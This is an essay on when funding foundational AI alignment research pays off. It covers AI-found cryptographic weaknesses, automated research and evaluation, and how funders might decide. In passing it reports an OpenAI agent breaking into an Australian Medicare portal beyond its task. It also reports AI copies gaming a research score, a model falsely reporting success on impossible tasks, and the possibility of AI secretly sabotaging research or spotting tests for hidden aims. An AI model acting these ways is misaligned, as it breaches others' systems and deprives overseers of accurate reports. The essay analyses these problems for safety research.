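On 5 December 2026, Anthropic (2026) published a joint statement with OpenAI about weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. Researchers at the two companies had found the weaknesses separately in recent months while testing unreleased models. The companies reported them to the US government and consulted it on what to disclose and when. *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) reports that three days before the statement, the National Security Agency (NSA) told the owners and operators of the government's most sensitive networks to "immediately accelerate" their move to encryption that quantum computers can't break, which relies on different mathematics. Anthropic and OpenAI moved up their own switch to this encryption by several years, to the first half of 2027.

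The companies write that they reported the weaknesses "promptly". Outsiders can't check this because the companies are withholding the exact dates of discovery. Still, they found the weaknesses, informed the government and changed their own plans within months.

The other warning concerned Medicare, Australia's public health insurance. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the incident from emails and text messages that the government gave to parliament. Early on 19 June, an internal OpenAI agent assigned to research medical spending hacked into a Medicare statistics portal and retrieved non-public data. OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident by 12 August, after reviewing billions of agent runs. On 10 September, OpenAI emailed Services Australia, the agency responsible, at its address for public tip-offs. Staff opened the email almost 36 hours later,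 during a daily inbox check, and confirmed the vulnerability on 15 September. The prime minister's office and the national cyber security officials learned of the breach nine days after the email was sent.

| Stage | Days |
|---|---|
| From the break-in to OpenAI's internal record | up to 54 |
| From the record to the email | at least 29 |
| From the email to the prime minister's office | 9 |

OpenAI held the finding for nearly all of the three months. The prime minister, Anthony Albanese, said the company had taken "way too long" (Kobie, 2026, *Australian prime minister says it took ‘way too long’*). He also complained to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman (Hollingworth, 2026, *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare “unacceptable”*). The government's nine days also matter, because that is a long time when an outsider has already entered a computer system, even if it is short compared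 with the time a medical guideline takes.

The break-in was the easier finding to understand, since anyone can grasp that a program got into a computer without permission, but few officials could follow the mathematics of a cipher. Ease of understanding therefore can't explain why the cryptographic finding moved faster. The companies' contacts probably helped. In late September, six companies including Anthropic and OpenAI had signed voluntary safety commitments at the White House (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord*). The Director of National Intelligence referred to those commitments in a statement on 5 December and called cooperation between the companies and the government essential. By contrast, Australia's first notice of the Medicare incident went to a public inbox.

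The companies also had less to lose by reporting the weaknesses in the mathematics, because those had always existed and finding them reflected well on the people who did. In the Medicare case, OpenAI had to report that its own agent had broken into a foreign government's system. An alignment result that casts doubt on a company's product would be closer to the Medicare case, and outside researchers, who have no product to protect, may be quicker to pass it on.

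Most of all, the US government already had a plan that the cryptographic finding could speed up. An executive order of June 2026 required agencies to move their most important systems to the new encryption by 2030 for exchanging keys and by 2031 for digital signatures, and to finish the whole move by 2035. The NSA's advice also came just before a 1 January deadline it had already set for national security systems, as Otto noted in *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (2026). Officials only had to call for a faster move, which is the same advantage that the American cities' existing letters had over new ones. The cryptographer Matthew Green, quoted in Willison (2026), had said in July that there could be no better time for AI to become good at breaking codes, since the world was already changing its algorithms.

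Even so, the warnings caused confusion. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) describes a "chaotic rollout" in which cybersecurity experts struggled to tell how serious the threat was. Agencies in the US, Britain and Australia and eight large technology companies called for a faster transition (Kovacs, *Governments, Tech Giants Urge Faster Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography*, 2026). On the same day, three US offices announced that there was no immediate and widespread threat. The price of Bitcoin plunged. Experts who spoke to Geller for *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion* (2026) had seen no evidence that AI had cracked modern encryption, but they still advised businesses to switch quickly. Officials were able to act on the finding before most people understood it because the advice was the same whether the threat was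 large or small.

### Could a conceptual result move as fast?

Suppose a theorist proves that, under plausible assumptions about training, no test of an AI system's behaviour can distinguish a system that shares its developers' aims from one that is pretending to. This finding would be important but hard to pass on, because readers would have to judge whether the assumptions hold for real systems, and they couldn't settle that by running a program.

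Green discusses the same difficulty in *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026), which covers two attacks found by Anthropic's models. One was a complete attack on a weakened version of HAWK, a digital signature scheme. Anyone who doubted it could run the code for a few hours and see whether it recovered the secret keys. The other, a subtler speed-up in attacking the cipher AES, is much harder to check. A computer can verify a formal proof, but human experts still have to confirm that the theorem means what its authors think. For alignment, they would also have to decide whether the theorem describes an actual neural network.

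The week of the encryption warnings included a fair test of whether a theoretical finding that arrives in time changes a decision. On 30 November, Anthropic published an attack on lattices, the type of mathematics behind the new quantum-resistant standards. It had already shown the work to the US government and to a panel of outside cryptographers, the Cryptography Incident Review Group, so experts had checked the result before it was public. The attack was not practical, and Anthropic wrote only that it lowered long-term confidence in some lattices. Two days later, the NSA's new guidance left the lattice standards unchanged. This may well have been the correct decision, since the agency had no better replacement and the older methods had problems of their own. An alignment theorem that undermined the standard way of training AI, without providing an alternative, would meet the same obstacle,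 and the AI companies would have much more money at stake.

Researchers could make such a result easier to act on by training a small model that passes every current test and then visibly misbehaves, so that sceptics can run it themselves. They could also propose a specific change to a test that companies already perform before a release. A standing panel of reviewers would help too, provided that companies and governments agreed to trust it before knowing what it would find. Resolution's plan to exhibit obstacles to alignment and be loud about them depends on such work, as would any attempt to persuade a company's leaders to assign their AI systems to work on an unfinished theory.

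In the earlier example with invented figures, the grant had an expected net gain of $50 million when the chance of uptake, *u*, was 40%. If a theorem alone has only a 15% chance of uptake, the same grant has an expected net loss of $25 million. Demonstrations and reviewers that raised the chance back to 40% would be worth up to $75 million, more than the $50 million the research itself costs.

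## What failed or late research still yields

If a programme finds nothing, or finds its answer after a hard deadline, the funder gets only *R*, the formula's term for the value of what the work leaves behind. The earlier example with invented figures put *R* at $10 million for a $50 million grant. A failed programme can leave partial results, trained people, by-products for other fields and a better idea of how hard the problem is. A by-product that also misses the deadline may be worth no more than a late answer.

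### Partial results, by-products and people

The best measurements come from drug development, where most projects fail and companies have to disclose much of what they learn. In *Evaluation and Learning in R&D Investment*, Frankel, Krieger and colleagues (2025) followed 17,630 drug candidates, of which 1,379 won US approval. They looked for each candidate's successors, meaning drugs with very similar molecules that entered development after the candidate had reached human trials. The successors of an approved drug earned almost $30 million a year on average, and those of an unapproved drug about $6 million. But there were so many more unapproved drugs that their successors earned more in total, over $16 billion a year compared with about $10 billion.

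The Japanese firm Sankyo found that a compound called compactin lowered cholesterol in animals, but stopped developing it because of adverse effects. Merck then made a similar compound, lovastatin, which in 1987 became the first approved statin.

These totals are rough because the unapproved group includes drugs that companies were still testing, and a similar molecule doesn't prove that one company learned from another's failure. Still, Frankel and colleagues found that drugs that were more novel led to more successor revenue even though they failed more often, which is encouraging for foundational research. Failed projects also seem to yield more if they get as far as a test. According to *The Value of Failures in Pharmaceutical R&D*, patents from terminated projects received fewer citations than patents from successful ones, but more than patents with no clinical or preclinical data behind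 them.

The by-products of research can be worth more than its original goal. In 1964, the US National Cancer Institute began a search for viruses that cause cancer, hoping to develop a vaccine. MIT News' *In cancer research, a winding road to discovery* puts the cost at more than $6.5 billion over 15 years, in 2017 dollars. The researchers found no cancer viruses, but they did find oncogenes, genes that can cause many forms of cancer when activated. There is still no HIV vaccine, but according to *Forty years of investment in HIV research*, four effective Covid-19 vaccines rely on a technique that researchers developed to stabilise HIV's surface proteins.

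Trained people can move to a new problem faster than ideas can. *Leveraging lessons learned from the COVID-19 pandemic for HIV* describes how the HIV vaccine field already had a network of trial sites, with experts and trained clinical staff, when Covid arrived. In *The research foundation for COVID-19 vaccine development*, Messan, Sulima and colleagues (2023) examined the earlier careers of the 141 people who had published the most papers on Covid vaccines. More of them had worked on influenza, cancer or HIV than on coronaviruses, which ranked fifth. Yet papers on Covid vaccines cited earlier coronavirus research about three times as often as research on any other disease. People from other fields could do much of the work, but they needed results on the specific problem to build on. The sample includes papers on vaccination policy and public attitudes, so it is only a loose guide to who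 made the vaccines possible.

Some of that coronavirus research came too late for the 2003 SARS outbreak but became useful in 2020 because a related virus appeared. An alignment method found after the deadline would similarly help with later AI systems, if people still controlled them.

Most of these benefits took many years to appear, so a funder with a near deadline shouldn't count them in full. Suppose by-products and the deadline each arrive at a constant rate, with an average wait of ten years for a by-product and five for the deadline. On average, only a third of the by-products would then arrive in time. Trained researchers are useful immediately, although a funder should subtract what they would have contributed without the funding. Partial results may be worth more if AI systems can complete them.

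### How little one failure reveals

In the running example from the box model, the new $50 million grant has a 5% chance of success, and there is a 50% chance that a total of $50 billion would be enough. If the grant fails, the second figure falls, by Cotton-Barratt's rule for updating on failure, to

(50% − 5%) / (100% − 5%) ≈ 47%.

Five years of failure change the estimate so little because the $50 million grant had a 90% chance of failing even if $50 billion is enough to solve the problem.

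The failure of a more decisive attempt would reveal more. If the researchers had an 80% chance of solving the problem whenever it was solvable within the range, their failure would lower the estimate from 50% to 17%. For example, one team of cancer researchers tested patients for signs of adenoviruses, which cause tumours in newborn hamsters, and found none. In *Steve Oroszlan*, a memoir of the period, a member of the team recalls that they could no longer justify working on these viruses and switched to retroviruses. A funder who wants to learn from failure should therefore prefer projects that would probably succeed if their central idea were right.

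Researchers also learn from the way they fail, for instance if one obstacle defeats several different methods. Cotton-Barratt notes that people will often revise their estimates by more than his rule implies. Comparing similar people on different problems also helps. *Pandemics and the English Language* points out that the scientists still looking for an HIV vaccine are as skilled and dedicated as those who produced the Covid vaccines, which suggests that HIV is the harder problem.

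### A bad approach or a hard problem

A failure is harder to interpret when the approach may have been flawed. Wu (2026), in *Solving Problems of Unknown Difficulty*, models a solver who pays a fixed cost each time she comes up with a new approach. Each approach is either valid or flawed, and a flawed one never succeeds, however long she works on it. While she works on a valid one, her chance of success per unit of time is constant, and it is higher if the problem is easy. She doesn't know which approaches are valid or whether the problem is hard.

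The model has no fixed deadline, but it discounts later success at a constant rate. This is equivalent to a hard deadline that, until it arrives, is equally likely to arrive at any moment.

If she knew how hard the problem was, she would work on each approach for the same length of time and then abandon it for good. When she doesn't know, the best strategy is to alternate between new approaches and old ones. In one of Wu's examples, an approach has a 75% chance of being valid and the problem has a 50% chance of being hard. With time measured in years, a valid approach succeeds at a rate of 2 a year if the problem is easy and 1 a year if it is hard. The table applies Wu's formulas to this example.

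| Work so far, all without success | Chance that the problem is hard | Chance that the first approach is valid |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 75% |
| 1.06 years on the first approach | 60% | 41% |
| Another 1.06 years on the second approach | 69% | 43% |

When the second approach fails, she suspects more strongly that the problem is hard. This gives her another explanation for the first failure, so she becomes slightly more confident in the first approach. She then divides her time between the two for about seven weeks before paying for a third.

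The first approach's expected rate of success stays at about 0.52 a year while she works on the second. It doesn't rise, because even a valid approach takes longer on a hard problem. But the expected rate for a completely new approach falls from 1.05 to 0.98 a year, and she would have to spend resources to find one, so returning to old work for a few weeks becomes the better choice. With each further approach that fails, she works longer on the ones she has before looking for another.

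In Wu's model, the solver returns to her first idea because of what she has learned elsewhere, whereas in Carnehl and Schneider's model she returns because little time remains. A research programme can return to an earlier idea only if it keeps its notes and code, and it helps to keep some of the people who understand them.

### When a funder should stop

In Wu's model, the decision to stop depends on whether "hard" means slow or impossible. If a hard problem is still solvable, the solver never stops looking for new approaches, even if she would have refused the problem had she known it was hard. After years of failure, she becomes almost certain that all her existing approaches are flawed. Work on a flawed approach fails whether the problem is easy or hard, so those failures no longer suggest that the problem is hard. In the example above, the chance that the problem is hard is 69% after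 about a year on each of two approaches, but it falls to 57% after three years on each and to about 50% after six. She was willing to start when the chance was 50%, so she is willing to try a new approach.

If a problem is either easy or impossible, each failed approach makes it more likely to be impossible, so only a limited number of approaches are worth trying. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the problem is impossible, and a new approach costs a tenth of what a solution is worth. If the problem is solvable, a new approach is worth half a solution, allowing for delay and the chance that the approach is flawed. After two approaches have failed so thoroughly that both must be flawed, the chance that the problem is solvable has fallen from 90% to 36%. A third approach is then worth 0.18 of a solution, which is more than it costs. If that fails in the same way, the chance falls to 12% and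 a fourth approach is worth only 0.06 of a solution, so it is not worth funding.

Three is a small number because each approach had a 75% chance of being valid, which is far too optimistic for foundational AI safety. If the chance were 10% and a new approach took a hundredth of the resources that a solution does, she would be right to try dozens.

A funder should stop earlier than Wu's solver, whose working time is free and who has nothing better to do, because a funder's next dollar is worth spending on this programme only if it would do more good there than elsewhere. With the earlier invented figures and a 5% chance of an insight, the full $50 million grant was worth $10 million less than the best alternative. But the first dollars buy the most progress along the logarithmic scale. If the $10 million in value left by a failed programme and the $80 million from the best alternative both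 grow in proportion to spending, the programme is worth funding until it has spent about $13 million, after about 16 months.

At that point, the funder would still put the chance that $50 billion is enough at 49%. The funder can stop because each further dollar adds less to the chance of success, without concluding that the problem is hopeless. The calculation leaves out hiring and start-up costs, and good researchers may not join a programme that could close in 16 months.

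A funder should also count how many approaches the researchers have tried. In the example with a 10% chance of impossibility, two years of failure on a single approach raise that chance to 30%, but one year of failure on each of two approaches raises it to 47%. Researchers may not search widely enough without encouragement. Wu shows that someone who bears the cost of finding new approaches but receives only part of the reward will stay with each approach too long. This could easily happen in academic research, where changing direction may mean giving up years of expertise. Paying for the change would help. In some versions of Wu's model, the best contract tolerates early failure or even rewards it, though the analysis doesn't cover contracts with deadlines.

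A research team is easier to disband than to rebuild, which is one argument for continuing when in doubt. But researchers whose salaries depend on a programme have a reason to defend it, and outsiders may be unable to judge the work. It would therefore be sensible for the funder and the researchers to agree beforehand on which results, or how many failed approaches, would end the grant.

### What it is worth to know

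Evidence that a problem is hard has practical value only if it can change someone's decision. Suppose leaders must decide whether to go ahead with a powerful AI system or delay it, and there is a 30% chance that current safety methods are good enough. Going ahead yields 100 if they are and 0 if they aren't. Delay yields 60 either way.

Without further information, going ahead is worth 30 on average, so the leaders should delay and get 60. If they could learn the truth first, they would go ahead in the 30% of cases where present methods suffice and delay in the rest:

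0.3 × 100 + 0.7 × 60 = 72.

The information is worth 12, the difference between 72 and 60. If the leaders learn the truth after making an irreversible choice, the information is worth nothing to that decision, however good the research was.

Information is worth most when the choice is close. If present methods had a 60% chance of sufficing, both options would be worth 60, and knowing whether the methods suffice would be worth 24. At the original 30% chance, a test that is right 90% of the time is worth 6.6. A test that is right less than about 78% of the time is worth nothing, because delay would still be the better option even after a favourable result. For the same reason, a failure that shifts an estimate by three points, as in the running example, would usually be worth nothing.

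Drug companies change their plans when a competitor fails. In *Trials and Terminations*, Krieger (2021) studied more than 10,000 drug projects in the middle stage of human trials. He measured how much more often companies ended their own projects in the six months after another company's project failed.

| The failed project had | Change in the rate of ending projects |
|---|---|
| the same disease and the same technology | +109% |
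| a different disease and the same technology | +17% |
| the same disease and a different technology | no clear change |

Krieger estimates that companies redirected more than $2 billion of research spending because of such news. The study can't show that each decision was right, since some of the projects they ended might have worked. Companies responded less when their own projects were in the last stage of trials, probably because little uncertainty remained and they had already spent most of the money. If AI research is similar, news of a failed alignment method will mainly influence groups using the same method, and only if they hear it before committing themselves.

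### When safety research does harm

Partial results can make a decision worse if people trust them too much. Suppose the leaders in the last example treat a test that is right only 70% of the time as conclusive. They go ahead after every favourable result, although present methods suffice in only half of those cases. Their average outcome is 55.8, which is worse than the 60 they would have had if they had held back without the test, but much better than the 30 they would have had if they had gone ahead without it. A funder who worries about false confidence therefore has to consider how cautious the leaders would be without the research.

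Safety research can also bring the deadline closer. Training language models on people's comparisons of their outputs made the models better at following instructions, and therefore more useful as products. AE Studio's *Alignment can be the “Military-Grade Engineering” of AI* presents this overlap between safety and usefulness as an advantage, because developers would not have to give up their lead to make AI safer.

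A small acceleration of AI development could cancel the benefit of a grant. In the earlier two-step example, researchers had a 44% chance of producing a usable method with a deadline five years away. A grant that adds one percentage point to this chance would do no good overall if it also brought the deadline forward by five or six weeks. Spending $50 million on theory seems unlikely to speed up the whole AI industry by that much. Practical techniques are more likely to speed it up, but companies have commercial reasons to develop those anyway, so funding them does less good and less harm.

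Another objection comes from *Technical AI safety research plausibly increases p(doom)*, where p(doom) is slang for the probability of an AI catastrophe. Research that shows the need for more safeguards may slow down only the cautious AI companies, because reckless ones will ignore any safeguards that governments don't enforce and move ahead. This is plausible for expensive safeguards, but it doesn't apply to research that makes safeguards cheaper. If AE Studio is right that alignment can improve a product, cautious companies may even gain from it. A technique that makes AI more capable is unlikely to leave the companies that adopt it behind, so the two objections tend to apply to different projects.

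A more optimistic view is that imperfect safety work accumulates. AEI's *AI has been a race to the bottom towards alignment* draws on the political scientist Aaron Wildavsky, who argued that societies handle risk better by learning from failures than by trying to foresee them all. Each correction adds knowledge that makes the next one easier. The article cites as evidence the sharp fall in measured misalignment in 2025, while AI systems became more capable, but leaves open whether corrections can keep up. The argument also depends on people surviving each failure and being able to correct it. If Bensinger and colleagues are right about superintelligence, people would have no chance to correct the first serious failure.

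Foundational theory is usually too far from any product to do much harm. The exception would be a partial theory that made a nearly finished system reliable enough to sell but left a rare, catastrophic fault in place. A funder could guard against this by arranging in advance for independent reviewers to see sensitive results before publication. But if the reviewers hold back many results, other researchers will have less to build on if the programme fails.

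## Leaving unfinished research for AI systems to complete

An unfinished theory is worth much more if somebody can complete it before the deadline, and AI systems may be able to do this far faster than people. Vladimir_Nesov (2025) argues in *Short Timelines Don't Devalue Long Horizon Research* that researchers should therefore keep working on some problems that people alone would need decades to solve.

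Once AI systems can do alignment research, developers can most easily hand over questions that people have already set out clearly. Even a very incomplete research agenda can serve as a prompt. Without one, developers have to rely more on the AI's own judgement of what is worth studying. People can also direct an AI better if they understand the question themselves, so partial progress is useful even if it comes only months before AI takes over the work.

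The argument applies mainly to agent foundations and decision theory, since work on interpreting or controlling language models could plausibly be useful soon anyway. A long project that AI can finish depends on AI systems capable of doing the research arriving before the deadline, even if only shortly before, rather than on transformative AI arriving late enough for people to finish the work themselves.

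### What AI systems can finish in late 2026

The clearest evidence that AI can complete work that people left unfinished comes from mathematics. In early December 2026, djbinder ranked open problems by how often papers mention them and found that 32 of the top 100 had been resolved in the previous six months. That is more than were resolved from 1992 to 2025, when no single year had more than four. Among the top 300 problems, counterexamples made up only a fifth of the AI results, compared with a quarter of the human results of the past decade.

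People had already stated these problems precisely and, in many cases, developed a large body of theory around them. Bernhard Riemann stated his hypothesis in 1859, and the proof with Claude came 167 years later. This fits the argument for groundwork, although we can't tell from the record how much of the surrounding theory the AI systems needed. A precise statement is also far from enough for an AI system to solve a problem. According to Leech and colleagues, OpenAI's system fully solved about 6% of the roughly 4,000 problems the company gave it.

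AI systems are also taking over much of the research that produces better AI. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* (September 2026) estimates that Claude led about 26% of this work at the company in August, up from under 1% in February. According to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report on the figures, Anthropic listed about 15,000 research tasks from its internal records, and Claude models rated how much of each task AI performed. AI at least collaborated on more than 90% of the work, but none of it was done without people.

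To finish a theory, an AI also has to choose what to try next. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* describes a test of this at difficult points in real research sessions. Claude matched the human researcher's judgement 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026. AI systems have improved faster at tasks with a definite end. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* cites a benchmark in which an AI receives the code and data behind a published paper and must reproduce its results. The success rate was roughly 20% in 2024, and fifteen months later AI systems had nearly solved the benchmark.

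### Who would assign AI systems to the problem?

In a reply to Vladimir_Nesov, Nikola Jurkovic pointed out that groundwork is useful only if AI agents go on to pursue that line of research. This requires a company's leaders either to choose the research themselves or to defer to AI agents that choose it. If the leaders don't respect the research, the groundwork will probably be wasted. Jurkovic concluded that researchers should work on their credibility and on a widely accepted account of how their research would help.

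John Wentworth, who works on agent foundations, thought this overstated the importance of company leaders. No AI company had a large lead, and as long as one of them sold access to a model nearly as good as the best, outside researchers could use it to work on their own questions. He advised them to learn to use AI researchers productively.

Lucas Teixeira replied that AI companies control the computing power and will probably keep more of it for themselves once AI can automate research, leaving outsiders behind. Faster alignment research would then be little comfort if the research that makes AI more capable had sped up more. Wentworth doubted both that every company would stop selling to customers and that a lack of computing power would hold back alignment research.

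Thane Ruthenis suggested ways that safety researchers might lose access to the best AI models without any company intending to obstruct their work. A company that sold a model very useful for cyberattacks could face lawsuits and political pressure. If a model could run a profitable business, its developer might earn more by keeping it than by selling access. Companies might also sell their best models only to large, vetted customers.

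Events since then give each side some support. Claude's part in proving the Riemann hypothesis came from internal models that outsiders could not have used. But a delay in access does limited harm while progress is steady. According to The Next Web, the length of task that AI can complete reliably has been doubling about every four months. At that rate, a model three months behind the best can handle tasks about 60% as long. If the length doubled every month instead, the older model could handle tasks only an eighth as long, and privileged access would matter a great deal.

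Computing power seems less of an obstacle for many safety questions. Joe Carlsmith notes in *Can we safely automate alignment research?* that alignment experiments often need much less of it than experiments on making AI more capable. He allows for exceptions, such as research that requires repeating the expensive first stage of training in many different ways. A funder who pays for theory could reasonably also set aside money for AI labour and arrange early access to the best models.

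### Research with a score

The newest experiments in automated alignment research give AI systems a score to improve. In one from earlier in 2026, Anthropic used a small, weak model to teach a stronger one, to simulate a future in which people have to supervise AI more capable than they are. A score of 0 means the stronger model does no better than its teacher, and a score of 1 means it reaches its full ability.

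Two human researchers spent seven days on four of the most promising known methods and scored 0.23. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 then took over. According to The Decoder, each had its own workspace, access to a shared forum and a deliberately vague suggestion of where to start. After five more days and a combined 800 hours of work, they scored 0.97. This cost about $18,000, so a $50 million grant could pay for nearly 2,800 efforts of that size.

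The copies of Claude also raised the score in ways the researchers had not anticipated and did not want. According to The Decoder, the improvement vanished in production.

In August, Anthropic released a broader study in which Claude independently trained models to do better on public benchmarks of common alignment failures, such as deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). Claude's best method for reducing deception beat ideas from experienced researchers. The method also worked on a model 4.5 times larger and in a separate audit that tested behaviour over several turns of conversation. These results are better evidence than a high score on the original task, because a method that only exploits one benchmark should fail elsewhere. They don't show whether the method would make a far more capable system honest. Anthropic calls measuring the success of alignment research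 "enormously challenging".

### Problems where judging the answer is the hard part

Carlsmith sorts research by how people can evaluate it. In the easiest kind to evaluate, they check whether a number went up, as in the experiment with the weak teacher. In what he calls normal science, they must judge whether an experiment was sound, a hypothesis fits the data or a proof is correct. Scientists have a good record of settling such questions. He includes mathematics in this category because its methods of checking are strong.

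He calls the remaining kind conceptual research, in which people can only think about an answer and argue over it. His main examples are philosophy and forecasting the distant future, where disagreements last much longer than in the sciences. Einstein's theory of relativity doesn't count as conceptual in this sense, even though it transformed the basic concepts of physics, because physicists could check its mathematics and its predictions. Much of agent foundations has no such test yet, which makes it the hardest research to hand over safely, although the argument for groundwork is meant to be strongest there.

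Suppose that AI systems propose 1,000 solutions to a conceptual problem, of which 50 are right. Reviewers accept 90% of the right ones and 20% of the wrong ones. That gives them 45 right solutions and 190 wrong ones, so an accepted solution has only a 19% chance of being right. Ten times as many AI researchers would produce ten times as many accepted solutions, but still only 19% would be right. If the reviewers accepted only 1% of the wrong solutions, the chance would rise to 83%.

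Mathematicians can come close to that standard. Leech and colleagues report that 42% of OpenAI's results came with a complete proof in Lean, a program that checks every step. Within four days of the release, OpenAI had withdrawn three of its 372 results, and 14 others had needed repairs. A flaw in a theory of what makes an AI safe could go undetected for much longer, perhaps until after a company had released a dangerous system.

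Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think*, argue that this could happen even if no AI system is trying to deceive anyone. They were writing at the UK AI Security Institute, and their co-authors include Geoffrey Irving, Resolution's chief scientist. Training on human approval can leave in place the mistakes that reviewers miss, and AI systems also make mistakes that people would not think to look for. Some models already report success falsely. GPT-5.5 did so in 29% of cases in one test with impossible coding tasks. The testers could recognise the false reports because they knew the tasks were impossible, but people reviewing work on an open conceptual problem have no known answer to check it against.

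Bowkis and colleagues are also concerned about how developers combine many pieces of evidence into one estimate of risk. Suppose a new system has a 30% chance of being dangerous and has to pass five tests. A dangerous system would pass each test 20% of the time, and a safe system would always pass. If the tests' errors are independent, a system that passes all five has about a 1 in 7,300 chance of being dangerous. Now suppose the tests share an assumption that has a 10% chance of being false, and that a dangerous system would pass all five if it is false. A dangerous system would still pass each test 20% of the time overall, but a system that passes all five would have about a 1 in 24 chance of being dangerous. Copies of the same AI model, trained on the same data, could easily share such an assumption.

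Carlsmith is more hopeful, because he expects AI systems to help people judge research better. He would first automate the experimental research that people can evaluate well, and use much of that work to test methods of evaluating the rest. For instance, developers could keep recent results in string theory out of an AI's training data, then see whether physicists from other fields can use the AI to reproduce them. They could also plant subtle mistakes in philosophical arguments and measure which kinds of AI assistance help people find them.

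This plan seems sound as long as AI systems cooperate. Carlsmith notes that if they are secretly pursuing their own aims, they may sabotage research or hold back good ideas, and people would need much stronger ways to check their work. A commenter called Haiku rejected the groundwork argument, arguing that the AI doing the research would be untrustworthy. This objection is weaker for a formal proof, which anyone can check, than for a conceptual argument.

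### What AI labour does to the value of a grant

In the running example from the box model, each further doubling of research effort adds 5 percentage points to the chance of success, and a $50 million grant pays for the first doubling. AI labour could make the grant worth more or less than those 5 points.

Now suppose that before the deadline AI systems add work that would have cost $450 million if people had done it. Total effort without the grant is then ten times as large, so an extra dollar of human research adds a tenth as much to the chance of an answer. But the grant could also affect how much AI labour goes into the question.

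| AI work on the question without the grant | AI work with the grant | Percentage points that the grant adds |
|---|---|---|
| none | none | 5.0 |
| $450 million | $450 million | 0.7 |
| $450 million | $900 million | 5.0 |
| none | $900 million | 21.7 |

In the third case, the grant doubles total effort from $500 million to $1 billion. This is worth as much as the original doubling from $50 million to $100 million. In the last case, nobody would have assigned AI to the question without the groundwork, and the grant is worth more than four times what it would be without AI.

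Charbel-Raphaël, another critic, estimated that short timelines make long-term research about 10 times less useful. This is close to the second row, where the grant is worth a seventh of its original value, so a funder who expects the groundwork to attract no extra AI labour should roughly agree with Charbel-Raphaël. If the groundwork has a one-in-four chance of doubling the AI labour, as in the third row, the grant adds about 1.8 points and keeps more than a third of its original value. Charbel-Raphaël also warned that theorists have an obvious motive to believe an argument that keeps their work relevant, which is a good reason to ask someone outside the field to estimate the chance of doubling.

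In the table, AI work counts as much as human work of the same cost. For a conceptual problem, reviewers may be able to trust so little of the AI's output that it counts for only a tenth as much. The human research then adds 3.1 points instead of 0.7, if the grant doesn't change the amount of AI labour. Direct human effort therefore loses much more value on problems with checkable answers than on problems where the hard part is judgement.

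A doubling of effort is most plausible for neglected questions. Suppose a company moves $10 million worth of AI work from a question that has already received $1 billion of effort to one that has received $10 million. If a question gains 5 points each time the effort spent on it doubles, the company loses less than a tenth of a point on the first question and gains 5 points on the second. Even when computing power is scarce, there could be enough for a neglected question if someone persuades the company to move the work.

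### The risk of passing on a wrong idea

Charbel-Raphaël also worried that a mistaken agenda could be worse than none, because AI systems might entrench the error. Suppose a problem has four approaches, only one of which can work. Each has already received $50 million of effort, and AI systems are about to add $400 million in total. If the right approach follows the running example, splitting the new effort equally gives an 8.0% chance of success, while putting it all into the right approach gives 15.9%.

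The AI systems should therefore follow a human agenda exclusively only if it has at least a 50% chance of being right, twice that of a random guess. At 40%, following it exclusively lowers the chance of success to 6.4%. The agenda is still useful as a hint, since giving the favoured approach half of the effort and dividing the rest equally would raise the chance to 8.3%. People who hand over an agenda should record how confident they are and which alternatives they considered. Otherwise, an overly deferential AI system might treat a tentative proposal as an instruction.

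The calculation also assumes that the AI systems have time to do the work, including any steps they can't do in parallel. If companies go from AI systems that are capable researchers to superintelligence within weeks, they may assign nearly all of their AI labour to capabilities and leave the groundwork unread, unless they agree to use a lead or a pause for safety research. David Manheim, who supported the argument, thought superintelligence could remain far off even after the first AI systems of roughly human ability. AI would then have more time to build on what people had left.

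### Which human work gains value

A clear statement of a problem becomes more valuable when labour to solve it is plentiful. In mathematics, providing one includes checking the translation into formal language. When Leech and colleagues wrote about OpenAI's proofs, nobody had yet confirmed that the statements in Lean matched the original problems. AI safety theorists have the harder task of finding a statement that captures what people want from a safe system. For example, if a theorem's definition of honesty doesn't rule out misleading silence, an AI can prove the theorem without solving the problem people care about.

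Tests of success also become more valuable. Anthropic concluded from its weak-teacher experiment that the bottleneck in alignment research is moving from proposing and carrying out ideas to designing evaluations. A good evaluation gives AI researchers a score they can improve but doesn't reward methods that work only on that evaluation. Before handing over a problem, a research team could write several tests and hold some back to check the final result.

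People will also be needed to judge the AI systems' work. IT之家 reports that Anthropic's monitoring systems flag about 100,000 records of AI activity a week for further checks, and that people review about 50 of them. Jurkovic expected a period when AI agents would be good at carrying out research but poor at managing it, and companies would want human experts to supervise large numbers of them. Training such experts takes years, so a foundational programme that fails to solve its problem may still produce people who can recognise a solution. They could also supply examples of good work, which Carlsmith considers scarce because the field is young.

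Some data takes a long time to collect however much labour is available. A commenter, avturchin, gave the example of research on ageing, where AI may eventually do the analysis but someone has to follow people's health for decades first. In AI safety, a record of how successive generations of models behaved under the same tests might be similarly valuable. Researchers can't collect it later if companies have withdrawn the older models.

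Work loses the most value if AI will soon do it with little effort and people can easily check it. This includes writing routine experimental code, proving well-stated lemmas and tuning known methods against an existing benchmark. Jurkovic advised researchers to delay projects that need a lot of engineering until engineering takes little effort. But a working demonstration can win the credibility that an unfamiliar theory needs, and a team that expects the deadline within two years may not have time to wait.

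People should keep a few tasks even if AI could do them well, such as designing tests that the AI systems must not recognise. Bowkis and colleagues imagine an AI researcher that saves a test for hidden aims as "scheming_test.py", a file name that would reveal the test's purpose to the model. A human reviewer would probably catch this, but models can also identify a text's author from clues too subtle for people to notice. If a programme may have to hand its work to AI at short notice, it would be sensible to write these tests in the first year and store them where no model can read them.

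## Waiting to spend, or delaying the deadline

If AI systems will soon be able to do much of the research, a funder might do better to keep the money until then. A funder could also support people who work to slow AI development, which might give every researcher more time. Both options are alternatives to the $50 million grant, so the value of the better one may determine *A*, the formula's term for what the money would have achieved elsewhere.

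### Reasons to wait and reasons to start

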